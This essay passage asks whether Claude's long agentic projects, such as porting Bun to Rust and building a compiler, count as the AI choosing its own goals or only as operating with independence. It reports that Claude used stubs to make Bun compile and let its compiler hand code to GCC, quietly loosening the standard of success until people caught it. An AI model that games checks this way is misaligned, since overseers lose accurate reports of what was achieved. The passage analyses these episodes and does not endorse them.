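The engineer appears only in the July account, so this version assumes that Brown was describing the same job both times. That is likely, since both accounts involve the same chips and a weekend is not much shorter than three days. In this version, someone asked for the work, but it is still impressive because it was hard and specialised and went on for days with little supervision.

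### What a claim of goal selection would need

Any of these projects would be a case of goal selection only if the answer to the first question were different. Suppose Sumner had given Bun's bug reports to Claude and told it to do whatever would help users most. Claude might have compared new features, safer Zig code and a port to Rust, and chosen the port. Sumner would have cared a great deal about that choice, so it would have been more than delegated discretion over how to carry out his request. The choice would still have been Claude's even if Sumner had then monitored every workflow and pressed the merge button himself.

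Changing only the answers to the last four questions would have given Claude far more operating independence, but the goal would still have been Sumner's. For example, he could have chosen the port, let Claude plan all of it, been away for 11 days and accepted Claude's own assessment of the result.

The second question is less clear-cut, because an agent that changes the standard of success changes part of the goal. Claude came close to this when it used stubs to make Bun compile, and again when its compiler handed code to GCC. Sumner rejected the stubs, and Carlini recorded the reliance on GCC as a shortcoming, so both projects kept their original standard. If they had not noticed, Claude's looser standards would have taken effect without anyone agreeing to them.

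To judge such a claim, a reader would need to see the agent's instructions and some record of the alternatives it considered. Brown's paraphrase of the engineer's request, "hey, bring up this machine", already contains the objective. The API fixes are the only case where the published account leaves open whether Claude chose the goal. If the engineer asked it to "find a neglected problem and deal with it", Claude chose which problem to solve. But the request was more likely "fix these errors", which would make the goal the engineer's, since humans supply the goals according to the same essay.
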